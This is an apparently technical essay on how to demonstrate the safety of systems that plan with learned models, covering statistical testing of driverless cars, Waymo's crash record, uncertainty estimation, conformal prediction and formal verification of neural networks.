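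This view has lasted. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard for industrial electronics, recognises that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate by statistical testing. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) consider testing alone insufficient for anything beyond everyday risks, so their dependability perspective also requires near-complete understanding of the design.

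In the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied this arithmetic to driverless cars. American drivers were killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse, which would take 100 cars twelve and a half years, averaging 25 mph around the clock. If the cars did cause deaths, but 20% fewer than human drivers, the fleet would need about 5 billion miles for an even chance of demonstrating the difference and 11 billion for an 80% chance. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so an 80% chance of demonstrating a 20% reduction in reported injuries would take 161 million miles.

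Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting self-driving cars on sale. Their argument still holds for deaths, but two of their assumptions have turned out to be pessimistic for injuries. Fleets have grown far beyond 100 cars, and the improvement over human drivers appears to be much greater than 20%.

### What the driverless fleets have shown

On 24 September 2026, Waymo published an analysis of more than 270 million miles that its cars had driven by the end of June without anyone at the wheel. Quartz (2026) reported a total of just over 220 million miles at the end of March, so the fleet now adds about 50 million miles a quarter.

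The cars were in about 180 crashes with a reported injury, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 expected of human drivers covering the same distance in the same places. They were in about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 expected of human drivers. A count of 3 leaves a lot of uncertainty, but the upper end of its 95% confidence interval (just under 9) is still 85% below the human figure, if we treat the human figure as exact.

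Waymo made the comparison itself, but it used crash reports that it has to file with NHTSA, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. The human figures come from police records in the same counties, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives most. They include drunk and distracted drivers, because the question is how the cars compare with existing traffic. They also include old cars with worse brakes and fewer safety features, which could make Waymo look safer. An insurance study that Waymo cites suggests that this effect is small. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven vehicles and 90% lower than for recent models. Waymo's own comparison does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

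These results are strong evidence that Waymo's service injures fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the city streets where it operates. The benefit varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with 404 expected from the human benchmark, and in 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. These counts include crashes regardless of fault, including those in which another vehicle hit a Waymo car from behind.

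Waymo's record does not yet support a claim about deaths. Its length is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure assumes no deaths and uses a national benchmark that includes motorways and motorcycles. Even if driverless cars caused 80% fewer deaths than that benchmark, there would be a 45% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report deaths separately. At the present pace, it could have twice as many miles by about the end of 2027, which might be enough if the reduction is really as large as 80%.

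The comparison also excludes freeways, so it omits the closed-lane incidents that led to Waymo's freeway recalls. Analysts quoted by Quartz add that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

The record is also far too short to show a rate of 10⁻⁸ an hour. At 25 mph, 271 million miles takes about 11 million hours, less than 4% of the 300 million that the rule of three requires. The claim about injuries needs much less evidence because it compares the system with human drivers, whose crash rate is far above that target. In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers are in about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, or about 5 × 10⁻⁶ an hour at the same speed, which is 500 times the target.

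Crash counts are also weak evidence about the predictor alone, because they depend on the sensors, the planner, the guards, the maps and the remote staff who advise the cars in confusing situations, as well as on the forecasts. A mediocre predictor combined with a cautious planner could produce the same record. The logs behind the record may be more useful. With the frequencies assumed in the left-turn example, 11 million hours of driving would contain about 220,000 encounters with hidden pedestrians, over three times the 60,000 needed to test the predictor against its requirement. A company with such logs could compare its forecasts with what the pedestrians then did. It would have to publish that comparison, or show it to an assessor, before anyone else could rely on it.

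### Starting from what engineers already know

Engineers have some reason to think a system is safe before its first test, or they would not put it on the road. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) developed conservative Bayesian inference, a way to count this prior evidence without overstating it.

In ordinary Bayesian inference, the assessor has to give a probability for every possible failure rate before seeing any results. Hardly anyone can justify so much detail, and when the tests produce few failures or none, the unjustified detail can determine the answer. Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor only for a confidence θ that the failure rate is at or below some ambitious goal ε, and for a minimum failure rate that no vehicle can beat, because a tyre can always burst. Many different sets of beliefs fit these statements, and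 the method uses the set that gives the least favourable conclusion.

If the tests produce no failures, the least favourable beliefs put the good systems exactly at ε and the bad ones only just above the required rate p, where they are hardest to expose. After n failure-free hours, the confidence that the rate is no higher than p is then at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

For p = 10⁻⁸ an hour and a goal ten times stricter, 95% confidence requires the following:

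| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Failure-free hours needed | Years for 1,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 327 million | 37 |
| 80% | 173 million | 20 |
| 90% | 83 million | 9.5 |
| 94% | 21 million | 2.4 |

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise finds that high prior confidence could bring the required mileage down to a feasible level. But the reduction is large only for an assessor who was already nearly convinced, and a single failure can cancel it. With 90% prior confidence and a failure-rate floor of 10⁻¹⁴ an hour, one failure raises the requirement from 83 million hours to about 1.5 billion. This increase is harsh but reasonable, because an assessor who expected the system to be almost perfect should take a failure as a strong sign that it belongs to the bad group.

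Zhao and colleagues suggest that prior confidence could come from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as one that stops the car. It could also come from the history of similar systems, but Littlewood and Strigini show how slowly such a history builds confidence. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor began with no opinion of it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight earlier products that all proved ultra-reliable, and no maker of learned predictors has that many.

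### Dividing up the situations

Testers can also use an operational profile, which lists the situations a system will meet and the probability of each. If situation i makes up a share wᵢ of all encounters, and the predictor misses a share mᵢ of the pedestrians in it, the overall miss rate is Σ wᵢmᵢ.

Suppose that 90% of the encounters with hidden pedestrians happen in dry weather, where the predictor misses 1 in 100,000, and 10% happen in rain, where it misses 20 in 100,000. Overall, it misses 2.9 in 100,000, which is within the limit of 5. In a city where 30% of the encounters happen in rain, the same predictor misses 6.7 in 100,000 and exceeds the limit. A developer can work this out before sending any cars there, but only with the separate rates for dry weather and rain.

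In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) combine an operational profile with tests of robustness. They divide the possible inputs of an image classifier into small cells and estimate how often slight changes to an input within a cell produce a wrong label. They then weight each cell by how often its inputs occur in use. They do this so that evidence gathered around one input can also count for its neighbours. They tried the method on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle.

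Littlewood and Strigini had warned against this kind of extrapolation, because in software a tiny change of input can produce a completely different output. Dong and colleagues answer part of the objection by measuring how the model behaves near each input instead of assuming that it behaves smoothly. They must still assume that nearby inputs have the same correct label, which is less plausible for a predictor than for a classifier. A stop sign remains a stop sign when the picture gets slightly darker, but two almost identical merges can end with different cars going first. The number of cells also grows very quickly with the number of quantities that describe a scene. Finally, the profile is an estimate, and it is least accurate for the rare situations that matter most.

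### Making rare events common

In ordinary driving, nearly all the test time covers turns where nobody steps into the road. Ma and colleagues describe a "curse of rarity", in which the share of data that involves danger shrinks as scenes become more complex. They want validation to concentrate on informative scenarios rather than rely on them occurring by chance.

Testers can stage rare scenarios more often than they occur on the road and still obtain an unbiased failure rate if they weight each test by the scenario's probability on the road divided by its probability in the test. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed tests divided by the total number of tests. For example, if a pedestrian steps out in one of every 1,000 turns on the road but in half of the test turns, each failure to predict the pedestrian has a weight of 0.002. Collecting 60,000 such encounters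 then takes 120,000 turns instead of 60 million.

In 2023 Shuo Feng and colleagues demonstrated a version of this with a real automated car on test tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic. They used reinforcement learning to train the simulated vehicles to attempt dangerous manoeuvres when these were most informative and to drive normally otherwise. Evaluation ran 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary traffic. At the highest speed-up, 300 million hours of testing would take 3,000 hours.

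Accelerated testing is very good at measuring known dangers quickly, but only if the developer knows how often they occur on real roads. If the developer assumes that people step out in one turn in 1,000 and they actually do so in one in 500, the true failure rate is twice the estimate, however many tests the developer runs. The method is poor at revealing unknown dangers because its estimate leaves out any scenario that the simulated traffic cannot produce. A model of ordinary road users is unlikely to produce a pickup being towed backwards, for example.

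Systems that act slowly can also be tested faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that if each test takes a tenth of a second, one machine could test a system with one input a day to the flight standard in about 16 months. A system with ten inputs a second would take over a million years. They saw little use for this approach in flight control, which cannot slow down, and noted that checking whether each answer is right also takes time. The approach suits an insulin controller better, because it acts only every five minutes. By the same calculation, testing one would take about 380 years on one machine, or under five months on a thousand. However, the patients would have to be simulated, and whether simulated experience counts as evidence is a separate question.

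### What breaks the sums

All these calculations depend on the number of independent tests, which is easy to overcount when testing predictions. A car that updates its forecast ten times a second makes 20 forecasts during a two-second approach to a parked van, but if it has failed to detect a pedestrian, all 20 will probably be wrong. Similarly, a hundred cars passing the same van that morning provide less evidence than a hundred independent tests would.

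*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) models such dependence with a Markov chain, in which the chance of a failure depends on whether the previous run failed. Let p be the long-run failure rate and Λ the probability that one failure is followed directly by another. Failures then come in bursts with an average length of 1/(1 − Λ), and the number of failure-free tests needed for 95% confidence becomes roughly

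n ≈ 3 / [p(1 − Λ)].

If Λ is 0.9, the predictor needs 600,000 failure-free encounters instead of 60,000. A failure-free record contains no bursts from which to estimate Λ, so the assessor has to use judgment to choose its value. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to assessors who doubt that their tests are independent. In its worked example, this doubt lowers the confidence that the same failure-free tests support.

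Test evidence is also weaker when conditions change. Waymo states that the cities in its analysis have no appreciable snowfall, so its 271 million miles provide almost no evidence about driving in snow. In July 2026 the company was preparing to carry passengers in Denver, where it snows every winter. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert reliability in one environment into reliability in another, because nobody could measure how stressful an environment is for a program. Zhao and colleagues offer a partial solution when the assessor can justify a belief about how the old and new failure rates compare, for example that the new roads are easier. An assessor would find that belief hard to defend for Waymo's first winter in Denver.

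Software updates raise the same difficulty much more often. A repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse this can make a system. On the strictest view, every update resets the count of failure-free hours to zero. If Waymo replaced its software once a quarter, each version would drive about 2 million hours, and a quarter without failures would support a claim of only 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ failures an hour. Waymo pools the data from all its releases, arguing that dividing the miles would weaken the statistics and that researchers have long grouped different versions of automatic braking in the same way. Pooling is fair for judging the service's record so far, but using that record to predict how the next release will perform requires strong assumptions about that release.

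Developers sometimes point to a falling trend in disengagements, when a human driver takes over from the software. Zhao and colleagues consider this trend useful for planning but unsuitable for safety claims. They see a better case for reusing evidence from before a software update if the car's overall failure rate depends mainly on a simple safety subsystem that stays the same. Even then, a retrained predictor makes different mistakes, and the subsystem may be worse at catching them.

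A developer can recover some of the lost evidence by running the new predictor on old recordings. If the developer has logged 60,000 encounters with hidden pedestrians and kept them out of the training data, it can test the new version on all of them overnight. This works only where the new version would have acted as the old one did, because a recording doesn't show how people would have responded to different actions.

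## Can a learned model tell when its predictions are unreliable?

A failure rate measured in testing summarizes thousands of encounters, but the planner acts on one forecast at a time. If each forecast came with a reliable warning when it was likely to be wrong, a car could slow down for the doubtful ones and drive normally the rest of the time. Developers have several ways to produce such warnings, but most work best when the input looks different from the training data. They work less well for a crossing half hidden by a parked van, because that scene usually looks ordinary.

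### Disagreement between models

The usual method is to train several models, called an ensemble, on the same task and measure how much their predictions differ. An influential version is PETS, which Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. PETS trains five networks, each on its own random resample of the recordings. Network i predicts a mean μᵢ and a variance σᵢ² for the next state, and the variance of the combined forecast is

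average of the σᵢ² + variance of the μᵢ.

The average of the σᵢ² is an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the μᵢ, or disagreement, is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. For example, the networks might forecast how far a cyclist will be from the junction in one second. For an ordinary cyclist they give 3.9, 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 and 4.1 m, with a standard deviation of about 0.06 m. For a cyclist carrying a ladder they give 2.5, 3.0, 4.0, 5.0 and 5.5 m, with a standard deviation of 1.1 m. The mean forecast is 4.0 m in both cases, so only the disagreement shows that the planner should not rely on the forecast for the cyclist with the ladder.

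To produce a rollout, PETS starts many simulated copies of the current state and advances each with one of the networks. In one variant, each copy keeps the same network because the laws governing the real system do not change from step to step. Copies that follow different networks then diverge wherever the networks disagree. On a simulated running robot, PETS needed an eighth as much data as a leading method without a model. That result concerns learning speed and gives little evidence of how often disagreement indicates a dangerous forecast.

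A single network's variance is a poor substitute for disagreement among several networks because, as Chua and colleagues warn, it takes arbitrary values on inputs unlike the training data. But five networks of the same design, trained on samples of the same recordings, can all make the same mistake. Engineers use the term common-cause failure when supposedly redundant parts fail for one shared reason. If the recordings show very few people coming out from behind a van, all five networks may confidently predict an empty crossing.

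### Penalising uncertain plans

Once a developer has an uncertainty estimate u, the simplest use for it is to make uncertain plans less attractive. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, do this for policies that learn entirely from recordings. They replace the predicted reward r for taking action a in state s with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where λ sets the price of uncertainty. They prove that if u is never smaller than the model's true error, and λ is large enough, the penalised score never exceeds what the policy would really earn on average.

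A penalty can largely correct the planner's optimism if u is accurate. In the earlier example, the planner almost always picked one of the ten unfamiliar plans over the 90 familiar ones. If u equals the true standard deviation, the planner picks an unfamiliar plan about 74% of the time with λ = 1 and less than 2% of the time with λ = 3. But if the ensemble estimates the unfamiliar plans' standard deviation as 0.2 m instead of 1 m, the planner with λ = 3 picks one of them 97% of the time.

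Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their error estimate is heuristic. They compute u from the variance that the networks predict, which can be arbitrary on unfamiliar inputs. Later methods of this type typically use disagreement instead, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The λ in the proof is also very large. With rewards of at most 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, it is 99, so a model error of 0.01 on the proof's scale cancels almost the whole reward for a step. Developers therefore tune λ by trial, and the guarantee no longer strictly applies.

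MOPO has still proved useful. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts it to train policies for real robots. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) applies it to drug dosing, but notes that it often fails to match expert performance even when the recordings contain it. MOPO also has a problem in principle for critical systems, because a large enough reward can outweigh any penalty. MOReL, published the same year as MOPO, instead ends a rollout when uncertainty exceeds a fixed threshold. Yu and colleagues prefer MOPO's softer rule because it lets a policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar states, though this argument seems stronger for a simulated robot than for an insulin pump.

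### Calibration along a rollout

To measure calibration, testers sort forecasts into bins by their stated probability and compare the average forecast in each bin with how often the event happened. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin, and the maximum calibration error is the largest gap. Testers have to do this separately at each horizon of a rollout, because a model can be well calibrated one step ahead and badly overconfident fifty steps ahead. They also need to check whole paths, because a band around the forecast that contains the true position 95% of the time at each of 50 steps contains the entire path only 8% of the time if the misses are independent.

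Like average calibration in the van example, both measures can hide overconfidence about rare hazards. Suppose a model makes 10,000 collision forecasts. In 9,900 ordinary cases it forecasts 0.1%, which is correct. In 100 dangerous cases it forecasts 2%, but the true frequency is 20%. With the common choice of 20 equal bins, all the forecasts fall into the lowest bin, from 0 to 5%. The average forecast there is 0.12% and the observed frequency is 0.30%, so both the expected and the maximum error are only about 0.002, even though the model understates the risk tenfold in the dangerous cases.

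Video models often have billions of parameters, so a full ensemble would take an impractical amount of compute. *How Confident are Video Models?* (2025) presents an early method that estimates confidence for a generated video as a whole. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) produces a separate estimate for each small patch of each frame. It adds a network, C³, that reads the video model's internal features and outputs, for each patch, a probability q that the error is below a chosen threshold. One version of C³ is trained to minimise (q − y)², where y is 1 if the error was below the threshold and 0 otherwise. The average loss is lowest when q equals the true probability. For example, if the true probability is 20%, the average loss is 0.160 for q = 0.20 and 0.196 for q = 0.01.

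Mei and colleagues tested C³ on recordings of robot arms. On DROID, a large and varied collection, the expected calibration error was 0.07 and the maximum was 0.17. They then recorded 50 runs on a real arm under unfamiliar conditions, such as strange lighting, new objects, or a towel attached to the gripper. The expected calibration error rose only to 0.10. The confidence maps marked as doubtful the areas hidden behind the arm and several of the model's hallucinations, including a carrot that was not in the scene.

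Well-calibrated confidence scores can still fail to identify bad predictions. The correlation between C³'s confidence and the actual error was −0.37 for the best version and −0.15 on DROID, where −1 would be ideal, so many bad patches got high confidence. Measuring the variation across several generated videos worked slightly better but took more computation. An average gap of seven percentage points is far too large for a planner that has to distinguish a 0.1% chance of a collision from a 1% chance. The theoretical guarantee of calibration holds only within the training distribution, and the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) finds the same limit in such methods generally.

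### Conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction takes a model as it is and measures how large a margin its forecasts need. Suppose engineers want a bound that the error in a cyclist's predicted position exceeds at most 1% of the time. They set aside 999 cases that the model did not train on, compute its error in each, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. With N cases and a permitted miss rate α, the bound is the error at position

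⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is 0.99 × 1,000, so the bound is the 990th smallest error. If it is 0.7 m, the planner treats the cyclist as being anywhere within 0.7 m of the forecast.

The proof is short. If nothing distinguishes the next case from the 999 old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 among all the errors. It exceeds the bound only if it is among the ten largest, and the chance of that is 1%. The proof does not depend on how the model works, so the method suits a network that nobody can inspect, although a poor model gets a wide bound.

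A planner usually needs the bound to hold for a whole rollout. The simplest correction divides the permitted miss rate among the steps. For 50 steps, each gets 1%/50 = 0.02%, and the formula gives a usable position only if N is at least 4,999. With exactly 4,999 cases, the bound at each step is the largest error recorded at that step, so a single outlier can set it. Another approach needs less data. It reduces each recorded rollout to one number, such as its largest error over the 50 steps, and applies the formula to those numbers. With 999 rollouts, the bound is again the 990th smallest.

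The 1% miss rate is an average over all the sets of 999 cases that the engineers might have collected. For any one set, the true miss rate will usually lie between about 0.5% and 1.7%. The 1% is also an average over situations. If somebody steps out from behind a van in one turn in 1,000, the bound could fail in every such turn, and those failures would account for only a tenth of the permitted misses. Engineers can calibrate on those encounters alone, but for a miss rate of 5 in 100,000 they would need at least 19,999 encounters.

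### When the planner reacts to the forecast

The proof requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that they would be equally probable in any order. Independent draws from one fixed source satisfy this requirement, but successive moments of one journey do not, because each depends on the one before. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) therefore calibrate on whole trajectories, which they assume are independent of one another.

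A planner that uses the bound breaks the assumption in another way. Suppose the 999 errors come from journeys with a cautious planner that left cyclists two metres of room. Given a bound of 0.7 m, the new planner passes them at one metre. Some cyclists swerve, which they seldom did in the calibration data, and the errors grow. The planner also tends to choose plans whose forecast errors make them look safer than they are. If it compares 100 plans with independent errors, each with a 1% chance of exceeding its bound, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Engineers can collect new calibration data with the new planner, but the resulting bound changes the planner's behaviour again.

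Adaptive versions of the method recover part of the guarantee by adjusting the bound during operation. In a rule that Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, the system updates its working miss rate after each outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − mₜ),

where mₜ is 1 if the last error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With a target α of 1% and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers αₜ by about half a percentage point, which widens the bound, and each success raises it very slightly. The long-run miss rate then approaches 1% even if the planner changes everyone's behaviour. But the convergence is slow. After 10,000 forecasts the rule guarantees a miss rate within two percentage points of the target, and a guarantee of a tenth of a point takes about 200,000.

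The adaptive rule also reacts only after a miss, so it cannot prevent the first one, which in a car may mean a collision. Two misses close together can push αₜ down to 0.01%. At that level, 999 calibration errors are too few to give a finite bound, so the planner has no usable forecast. The rule works much better for frequent, mild errors, such as a glucose forecast that runs slightly high all afternoon, than for rare, catastrophic ones.

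### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector can also check whether the input resembles the training data, ignoring the size of the error. Some detectors measure the distance from the current internal state to the nearest states in training. Others use a network trained to imitate a second, fixed network with random weights. The imitation is good on inputs like those used in training and tends to be poor on others, so a large mismatch between the two networks' outputs suggests an unfamiliar input.

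Checking only the predicted state can miss serious errors. Seo and colleagues describe a simulated car whose world model was trained without data from inside a forbidden area. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove in, the predicted car jumped to a safe place from the training data. Each predicted state looked familiar, and only the jump between states was wrong. In a related test, a detector that used only states had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on safe and unsafe cases) of 77%. A detector that used the state together with the action reached 92%, and ensemble disagreement reached 94%.

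Seo and colleagues had a simulated robot arm pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one, from 1,000 starting positions. With no safety filter, 41% of attempts failed. A filter that relied on the world model alone reduced this to 30%, and one that also treated high disagreement among predictions as dangerous reduced it to 20%. The second filter left 8% of attempts unfinished, compared with 1% for the first. A version that did not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty reduced failures to 18% but left 28% of attempts unfinished, because it also treated ordinary randomness as dangerous. They set the threshold by conformal prediction on familiar data, so the guarantee limits false alarms but does not cover how many unfamiliar situations the detector catches.

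In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found a more troubling failure in rollouts from Dreamer-type models. They trained the models on four simulated control tasks and used the disagreement among five predictors as a measure of uncertainty. They then produced 50-step rollouts from familiar and unfamiliar starting states, ran the same actions in the simulator, and measured the true error by comparing body positions. In rollouts from unfamiliar states, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level seen in rollouts from familiar states, while the true error kept growing. This happened because the rollouts drifted towards states that were common in training, where the five predictors agree. The models also systematically overestimated the reward. A forecast of an unfamiliar junction could similarly turn into a confident forecast of an ordinary one.

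The first few steps of disagreement were still informative, so a system should remember an early warning even if later steps look certain. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) build this into LucidWM, the model they present in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*. Each prediction has a learned amount of evidence, S, and a doubt of 2/(2 + S), so the doubt is 1% when S = 198 and 50% when S = 2. The trust in a step is roughly one minus its doubt. The system multiplies these trust values along the rollout, so later steps cannot restore trust lost early. After fifty steps with a trust of 0.98 each, the remaining trust is 0.36.

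Wen and colleagues compared LucidWM with many other warning signals on four kinds of world model. In one test, they opened a sealed room in a simulated maze and scored each signal by how often it gave a frame from the new room a stronger warning than a familiar frame. Guessing scores 0.5. On DreamerV3, an ensemble scored 0.21, so its warnings were usually weaker in the new room than in the rest of the maze, probably because the room had the same walls as everywhere else, which made the next image easy to predict. LucidWM scored 0.77 on DreamerV3 and between 0.82 and 0.96 on the other three models. Some of the other signals did well on one model and badly on another.

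LucidWM's developers obtained these results in simulated tasks and games, and 0.77 still means that the familiar frame gets the stronger warning in 23 of 100 pairs. The results are consistent with the block experiment, where disagreement helped, because the two tests involve different kinds of novelty. A robot moving in a way it has never tried can make the networks' predictions disagree, whereas a new arrangement of familiar walls may not.

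### Comparing predictions with what happens

A monitor can also store each forecast and compare it with the next sensor readings. It usually divides the error by the error size the model predicted and raises an alarm if the result stays large for several readings. This requires no labels or second model, and it tests the model under current conditions.

Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s brakes on an icy road. Its model predicts a deceleration of 6 m/s², but the car manages only 1.5 m/s². After 0.2 seconds it is moving at 9.7 m/s instead of the predicted 8.8 m/s, a difference that any wheel-speed sensor can detect. The car detects the error quickly, but it still needs 33 m to stop instead of 8.3 m. Knowing about the error helps at the next junction, or at this one if the car tested its brakes earlier. A prediction of whether a pedestrian will step out in two seconds can't be checked until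 those two seconds have passed, and by then the car has usually committed to a manoeuvre.

A small prediction error does not prove that the situation is safe, either. In the maze test on DreamerV3, the error in predicting the next frame scored 0.10, even worse than the ensemble, because the new room was very easy to predict. A designer could not fix this by reversing the signal, because the monitor would then treat large prediction errors as signs of safety.

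Experiments with laboratory robots have given more encouraging results. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) describes a world model trained only on successful runs of a real two-armed robot. The model's uncertainty reliably separated normal runs from failing ones as they happened, though it may also raise an alarm at a harmless change, such as a new background colour. *Foresight* (2026) also detects failures from a world model's internal states, and sets its alarm threshold by conformal prediction on successful runs. As in the block experiment, such a threshold controls false alarms, but the share of missed failures has to be measured separately. False alarms matter too, because at 20 left turns an hour, a false-alarm rate of 1% per turn would interrupt the journey every five hours on average.

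### Hazards that the model does not represent

All these methods rely on the model's inputs and predictions. If the sensors did not record the pedestrian behind the van, the input is an ordinary picture of a van at a junction. Every network in the ensemble gets the same picture, the detector classifies it as familiar, and each forecast matches the next frame until the pedestrian steps out.

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) demonstrated the problem on a real robot arm. The arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and a safety filter based on a world model was supposed to lift the pan before the wax overheated. With a thermal camera, the filter lifted it in all 20 trials. With an ordinary camera, which cannot measure temperature, it failed in 85% of trials. A simple classifier could label the ordinary images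 as safe or unsafe with 87% accuracy, so an accuracy test would have given little warning of these failures. By a stricter measure, the ordinary images removed only 22% of the uncertainty about safety, compared with 80% for the thermal images.

A partial remedy was to train another model to predict thermal images from ordinary ones, then run it without the thermal camera. The filter using this model lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but at widely varying temperatures and often much too early. The model had apparently learned from this training that lifting prevents overheating, but it still could not measure how hot the wax was.

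In a second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. With a camera alone, the model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. With a touch sensor in the gripper, it made that mistake once. Kim and colleagues then used conformal prediction on 50 recorded spills to set the predicted spill probability at which the robot should abandon a movement, aiming to let through 12% of spills. The threshold was 24% with touch sensing and 2% with the camera alone. Both versions then spilled in 14% of 50 trials with a full bottle, close to the target. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the robot went ahead 60% of the time with touch sensing and 18% with only a camera.

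Calibration worked here because the engineers knew about spills and could record 50 of them. It did not show which bottles were full, so the robot with only a camera had to treat nearly every bottle as full. A car calibrated the same way for hidden pedestrians would slow down for nearly every van parked at a crossing, much as the simple rule about hidden areas requires.

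## Can safety be proved for a system that plans with a learned model?

Conformal bounds and ensemble warnings are based on samples, so they can fail on cases unlike those samples. A mathematical proof covers every case its assumptions allow, including untested ones. For a system that plans with a learned model, the value of a proof depends on what it is about.

Engineers can prove a property of a single network, for instance that no input in a given range produces a certain output. They can also prove a closed-loop property, that a controller keeps a modelled environment safe step after step. Neither proof establishes that the real environment behaves like the model. That is always an assumption, which engineers have to support with measurements and physical arguments.

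### Proofs about a network

ACAS Xu, the version of the collision-avoidance system ACAS X for large drones, is a classic test case for network proofs. It advises turns. Its table of advice took up over 2 GB, a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace the table, which together need less than 3 MB. Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice between the tested points.

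*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool that can prove that no input makes a neural network violate a given property. Each of the 300 neurons in an ACAS Xu network outputs max(0, x), so it either passes on its input x or outputs zero. If we knew which neurons did which, the network would reduce to linear equations, which computers solve easily. But there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex searches for an input that violates the property, temporarily allowing some neurons' outputs to differ from max(0, x). It then corrects these neurons one at a time, and splits the problem into two cases only when a neuron has needed correction five times. If every case ends in a contradiction, no violating input exists.

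Reluplex ran 171 checks of ten properties. It proved the property in 130 of them, found a counterexample in 36 and ran out of time in five. For example, it proved that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead in the specified range. One counterexample was an input for which a network's output differed from the original table, and the developers planned to retrain that network. The other 35 concerned a rule that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow. The developers later decided that breaking this rule was acceptable, so the specification was at fault in those cases.

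These proofs do not show that drones following the advice avoid collisions. Proving that would require a model of how both aircraft move after each piece of advice, which Katz and colleagues left to future work. Their tool also used rounded arithmetic, so they could not fully guarantee its answers.

Verifiers have since become much faster. In 2017, proving one property on 41 of the networks took four and a half days in total. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the 13 competing tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu cases with a limit of 116 seconds per case. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

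### How large a network can be

The largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million parameters and classifies photographs. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties set for this network, each stating that small changes to certain pixels do not change the label. But it proved only 123 of 200 such properties for two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200. The organisers had removed most cases with known counterexamples from this test, so it was very unlikely to expose a verifier that reports false proofs.

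Size is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, because the type of network and the range of inputs the proof has to cover also matter. Katz and colleagues showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so the worst cases probably take exponentially long. For this reason, verifiers for large networks are usually "sound but incomplete", as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains. They calculate a region that is certain to contain every possible output but may be larger than necessary. If the region contains no unsafe outputs, the property holds. Otherwise the property may still hold, but the verifier has to stop without an answer or divide the problem.

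Many world models read sequences of tokens, which also makes safety harder to prove. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query such a model may have to try every sequence in the worst case. With a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, there are 10²⁸⁸ sequences of 96 tokens. The verifier can do better only if the inputs have structure it can exploit.

A harder problem is that nobody can write the most important properties in terms of pixels. A proof that a predictor's output barely changes when every pixel gets slightly brighter is useful against camera noise, but it gives no assurance about a pedestrian behind a parked van. The set of all images of a junction where somebody is about to step out can't be defined as a range of pixel values.

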